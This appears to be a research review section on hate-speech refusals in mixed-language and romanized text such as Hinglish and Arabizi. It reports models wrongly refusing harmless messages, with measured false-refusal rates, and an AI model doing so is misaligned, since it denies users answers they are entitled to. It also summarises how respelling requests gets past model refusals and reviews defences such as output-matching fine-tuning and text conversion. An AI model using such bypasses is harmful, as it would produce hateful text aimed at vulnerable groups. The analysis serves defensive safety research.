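The main refusal studies of mixed and romanized text don't report how many slurs the models wrote. Aswal and Jaiswal label each reply harmful or not, Yoo and colleagues score it from 0 to 1, and Kabir and colleagues grade its compliance from 0 to 3. On all three scales, a reply full of slurs can get the same mark as a polite argument for excluding a caste.

Counting slurs would require a tool that recognises the spellings models use. Detoxify's 6.7% suggests that an English tool would miss most of the romanized ones. A list such as Tattle's could supply Hindi words, but someone would have to add the spelling variants and then read the matches, because a reply may quote a slur to explain or condemn it.

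## How can refusals hold without turning away people who mix languages?

Developers can retrain the model, convert unusual text before checking it, or add mixed and romanized examples to the safety data. Retraining and conversion each sharply reduced harmful replies in a small test, but neither test measured how many harmless requests the model then refused. This matters because many models already refuse some harmless messages in mixed or romanized text. None of the refusal rates in this section is for hate-speech requests alone.

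### Training Llama 3 to answer as it does in English

Aswal and Jaiswal tried to restore Llama 3's refusals of respelled Hinglish without showing it any new examples of refusals. They used pairs of prompts with the same meaning, one in English and one in respelled Hinglish, and trained the model as follows:

1. Freeze the layers up to 17, so that training can't change them. A classifier trained on English had worked on respelled text up to about this depth and failed further on.
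2. Give the model the English prompt, record the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and hold those probabilities fixed as the target.
3. Give it the respelled prompt and measure how far its probabilities are from the target.
4. Adjust layers 18 to 32 to reduce the difference.

The measure in step 3 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same:

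KL = sum of p × ln(p ÷ q),

where p is a token's probability after the English prompt and q is its probability after the respelled one. Suppose the English version of a harmful request gives a 90% chance of a reply that opens with a refusal and a 10% chance of one that opens with help, while the respelled version gives 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.79. Training pushes it towards zero, so the respelled request gets the same refusal as the English one.

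The researchers also tried matching the model's internal states instead of its outputs. This version rewards the model when its average state in each late layer points in the same direction for both prompts. They tested every version on their 521 automatically rewritten AdvBench requests, which cover many kinds of harm.

| Version of Llama 3 | Attack success | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 94% |
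| Internal states matched | 40% | 42% |
| Outputs matched | 19% | 86% |
| Both matched | 22% | 91% |

Matching outputs cut the number of harmful replies from about 240 to about 99. Matching internal states lowered attack success by only six points, and some of that drop may come from irrelevant answers rather than caution, since most of the replies that weren't refusals became irrelevant. The gap between 19% and 22% could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for the researchers' view that matching internal states interferes with matching outputs.

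### Does this show where refusals fail?

The experiment shows that the first 17 layers pass on enough information for later layers to refuse many respelled requests. Because the tokenizer was the same before and after training, the result also suggests that fragmented words don't completely hide the harm.

After that training, a classifier could again use the model's internal states in the late layers to separate harmful respelled prompts from safe ones, but the model still answered most of the requests it had answered before. Aswal and Jaiswal suggest that training had made the two sets of states similar in ways that the model's refusals don't depend on.

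They go further and call output matching "both necessary and sufficient" for recovering safety. "Sufficient" is too strong when 19% of the requests still succeeded. To show that it was necessary, they would have had to rule out other methods, such as ordinary refusal training on Hinglish. They also didn't train the early layers for comparison. Late layers can learn to compensate for a fault that arises earlier, so a successful repair in the late layers doesn't prove that the fault was there.

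At best, the method teaches a model to handle a respelled request as well as it handles the English one. That suits Llama 3, which gave harmful replies to about 6% of the hand-written English requests, but it would do little for Mistral, which gave them to 68%. Matching English outputs could also teach a model to reply in English to people who would prefer Hinglish.

The researchers tested only one small model and only Hindi mixed with English, using prompts respelled by their own automatic rewriter. The results may not hold for ordinary Hinglish, Arabizi, or the spellings people choose themselves.

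The most serious omission is a test on harmless text. A model that refused every respelled message would have an attack success rate of zero, and the relevance rate wouldn't reveal this because it excludes refusals. Aswal and Jaiswal had already made 460 harmless respelled prompts for their perplexity test, but they don't report how often the retrained model refused them. In principle, output matching should cause fewer harmless prompts to be refused than training on refusals alone, because the target for a harmless prompt is the normal English answer. Running those 460 prompts through the retrained model would check this with little extra work.

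### Converting the text before checking it

A developer can convert prompts before they reach the model, without changing the model itself. The converter might turn Arabizi into Arabic script, romanized Hindi into Devanagari, or either into English, and the safety check would then run on the converted text.

Al Ghanim and colleagues discuss three remedies for Arabic: conversion, safety training on Arabizi and transliteration, and adversarial training in standard Arabic, which uses examples altered to get past refusals. They think adversarial training would work best. They doubt that conversion is enough, because GPT-4 often converted or translated requests unprompted but still gave unsafe answers to other requests. They also doubt safety training on Arabizi and transliteration, because small changes to a transliterated request had got it past Claude's refusals.

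The researchers treat the convert-and-translate instruction described earlier, which cut GPT-4's unsafe answers from 63 to 4, as a stand-in for adversarial training, and they didn't train a model to compare the three. But the instruction is a favourable test of conversion. It also told GPT-4 to use its knowledge of sounds and of words that usually go together. When the researchers removed that advice, the count was 6, too close to 4 to show whether the advice mattered.

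Even with the full instruction, GPT-4 misunderstood 15.6% of the requests, down from 28.7%. Some errors came from converting Latin letters to Arabic ones mechanically, which produced the wrong words. Similar errors could occur in Hindi, where the romanized word "main" usually means "I" and a converter that took it for English would garble the sentence. An error can hide a harmful request or make a harmless one look harmful, and Al Ghanim and colleagues didn't test the instruction on harmless requests.

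Converting a remark to English can also change how offensive a model rates it, as the Urdu and Hindi rating tests showed. The model may therefore wrongly flag more friendly rudeness and miss insults that depend on slang, a surname or a caste title.

English is not always the better language for the check. *Command A*, Cohere's 2025 report on the model of that name, describes a judge that read replies in English translation for some languages and in the original for others, depending on which had worked better in earlier tests. A developer could make the same choice for each form of writing.

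Delay is harder to judge because none of these studies measured it. If a converter writes 100 tokens a second, a 50-token message takes half a second to convert before the safety check can begin. A developer could reduce the other drawbacks by converting only a copy for the check and letting the model answer the original message. A conversion error would then affect whether the user gets an answer, but not the answer itself.

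### Do refusals carry over from one mixture to another?

The most direct remedy for missing training data is to add refusals in Hinglish, Arabizi and Roman Urdu. Language, script and spelling combine in too many ways to cover them all, so its success depends largely on whether training on some combinations helps with the rest.

The evidence on whole languages is mixed. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) concludes that safety data from languages with plenty of text contains useful knowledge, but that models can't apply it reliably to other languages without some data in those languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) trained models on safety examples built from templates, leaving out 16 languages. Its result is more encouraging, but it comes from a test on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

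| Language | In training? | Harmless prompts Llama refused before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | 7.1% | 1.2% |
| Bengali | Yes | 20.8% | 1.1% |
| Basque | No | 22.0% | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | No | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| Bosnian | No | 17.8% | 0.0% |

So training can reduce mistaken refusals even in languages missing from the training data. But these figures don't measure how the model responds to harmful prompts, and a model can lower its rate of mistaken refusals just by refusing less. Bosnian is very close to Croatian, which was in the training data, so its improvement is less surprising than the one in Basque, which has no close relative.

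Mixtures may not follow the same pattern. According to *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey of research on mixed-language text and speech, fine-tuning on mixed text helps with the language pairs in the training data but limits how well models handle new pairs. The survey also describes a speech recogniser that improved on mixed Yoruba and English after fine-tuning but got worse at English. These findings come from tasks such as translation and speech recognition, not refusals.

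Safety classifiers provide closer evidence. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports that the guard model it introduced, also called PolyGuard, did worse on mixed-language requests than on English ones despite its multilingual training. Results from the small classifier in the Bangla study by Kabir and colleagues suggest that training on native-script data helps with mixtures that keep the script, while romanized text needs its own examples. Chat models might behave differently, and none of these studies trained a chat model to refuse requests in one language mixture and then tested it on another.

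Training a model on more mixed-language text doesn't always make it safer. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 14,600 examples that combined English with Arabic, French, German or Chinese. The model recovered part of the accuracy it had lost on mixed-language questions, but the training taught it to produce mixed text, not to refuse anything. A model that understands mixed text better but is no better at refusing could be more useful to someone seeking hateful text.

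The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on new or invented languages weakened safety even though all the examples were harmless. A company that adapts a model to Hinglish customer service should therefore repeat its refusal tests afterwards, in both English and Hinglish.

### Who should write the examples?

People who mix languages themselves and know the abuse are best placed to write refusal data. They can tell a caste insult from a joke between friends, and they will use spellings that a conversion program wouldn't produce. Tattle's workshops are the nearest model, but they produced Hindi prompts for testing, not replies for training. A refusal set would also need good replies, including helpful answers to harmless questions that contain the same words as abusive ones.

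This work costs more than translation, and it raises questions beyond pay. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, who interviewed 12 contributors and Tattle staff, describe an unresolved debate over how to reward contributors fairly once they count as experts, since a minimum or living wage may be too low. Tattle also had to consider what rights contributors should keep over their words and whose views should determine how others use the data. These questions matter more for hate speech because the prompts could help someone attack a model, and the people who write them often belong to the groups that hate speech targets.

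Hiring a few such writers to correct and extend machine-made data is a reasonable compromise. For *Command A*, Cohere translated its English set of harmless prompts that models might wrongly refuse, then had multilingual annotators refine the translations and add more natural prompts. The company reports that in five languages, including Arabic, no other model in its comparison did better on both safety and mistaken refusals. That result covers each language separately, not mixed-language prompts, and doesn't show how much the annotators contributed.

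### How often do models refuse harmless messages?

Measured refusal rates for harmless prompts range from zero to more than half, depending mostly on the model and on how hard the prompts are. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's 12-language South Asian safety test included 125 harmless prompts per language, such as a question about the capital of Kerala. Models refused about 4 to 9% of them overall. The highest rate was for Mistral in Punjabi, at 61.6% (77 of 125). All of these prompts were in native script.

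In their jailbreak study, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that models made fewer mistakes when they could answer freely. Nine of the 12 models refused none of the harmless prompts, while Sarvam 1 Base refused 17%. But each model was tested on only 120 harmless prompts, so a model that wrongly refuses 2% of them on average would still have about a one-in-eleven chance of refusing none. The prompts were also built from Wikipedia passages, which seldom resemble a heated conversation about religion or caste.

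Transliterating text into Latin letters can make such mistakes much more common, as it did for Llama 3 in Arabizi and Llama Guard 3 in romanized Bangla. When mixed-language messages kept each language in its own script, the guard models in the Bangla test raised at most about one extra false alarm per thousand safe messages.

Those averages don't separate out the people most likely to need words that look hateful. They might be writing counter-speech (replies that oppose hate), using a reclaimed term (a former slur that members of a group now apply to themselves), or asking what an insult means. None of the studies of mixed or romanized prompts gives a refusal rate for these uses. The closest figure is from social media, where Detoxify flagged 63% of harmless Hinglish posts that used slang or quoted abuse.

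In the Bangla study, Kabir and colleagues put PolyGuard or IndicGuard in front of six chat models. Every model then complied with fewer harmful requests in Bangla script and in mixed text, but the filters also blocked most of the offensive statements, even though these called for a useful answer.

A better test would borrow from *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), which has 580 prompts of 12 types. The safe prompts contain alarming words but are harmless, and each type also has unsafe prompts for comparison. Labels mark the words likely to cause a refusal, and the scoring separates full refusals from partial ones. A Hinglish version could pair a request to write a casteist taunt with a request to reply to one, using the same abusive word in both. A model that refused both would be reacting to the word rather than the request.

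### When false alarms outnumber the hateful requests

Even a small rate of mistakes can affect many people, because most messages are harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service receives a million mixed-language messages a day and one in 1,000 is a request for hateful text. If its filter catches 90% of those requests and wrongly flags 2% of the other messages, it catches 900 hateful requests a day but also flags 19,980 harmless messages.

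| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful requests | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless messages | 999,000 | 19,980 |

The filter blocks 22 harmless messages for every hateful request it catches. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 20 messages a day would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block. The filter would need a false-alarm rate of 0.09% to block only as many harmless messages as hateful requests. If its false-alarm rate were 19.8%, as Llama Guard 3's was on romanized Bangla, it would block almost 198,000 harmless messages a day.

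Published accuracy scores can make such a filter look better than it would be in use. The Hindi guard model that Bramhecha and colleagues trained on all their types of data classified 84.2% of user prompts correctly. If it erred equally often on safe and unsafe prompts, it would flag about 16% of harmless ones. Everyday chat is probably easier to classify than their test prompts, but that rate would have to be far lower before the filter could block messages by itself.

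A flag could instead send the message to a slower, more careful check, perhaps one that covers both the original and a converted version. Suppose this check clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the correct flags. The service would then block 999 harmless messages and 855 hateful requests, and only about 2% of messages would have to wait. The gain would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes on slang, so developers would need to test them together on real Hinglish, including questions about what an insult means.
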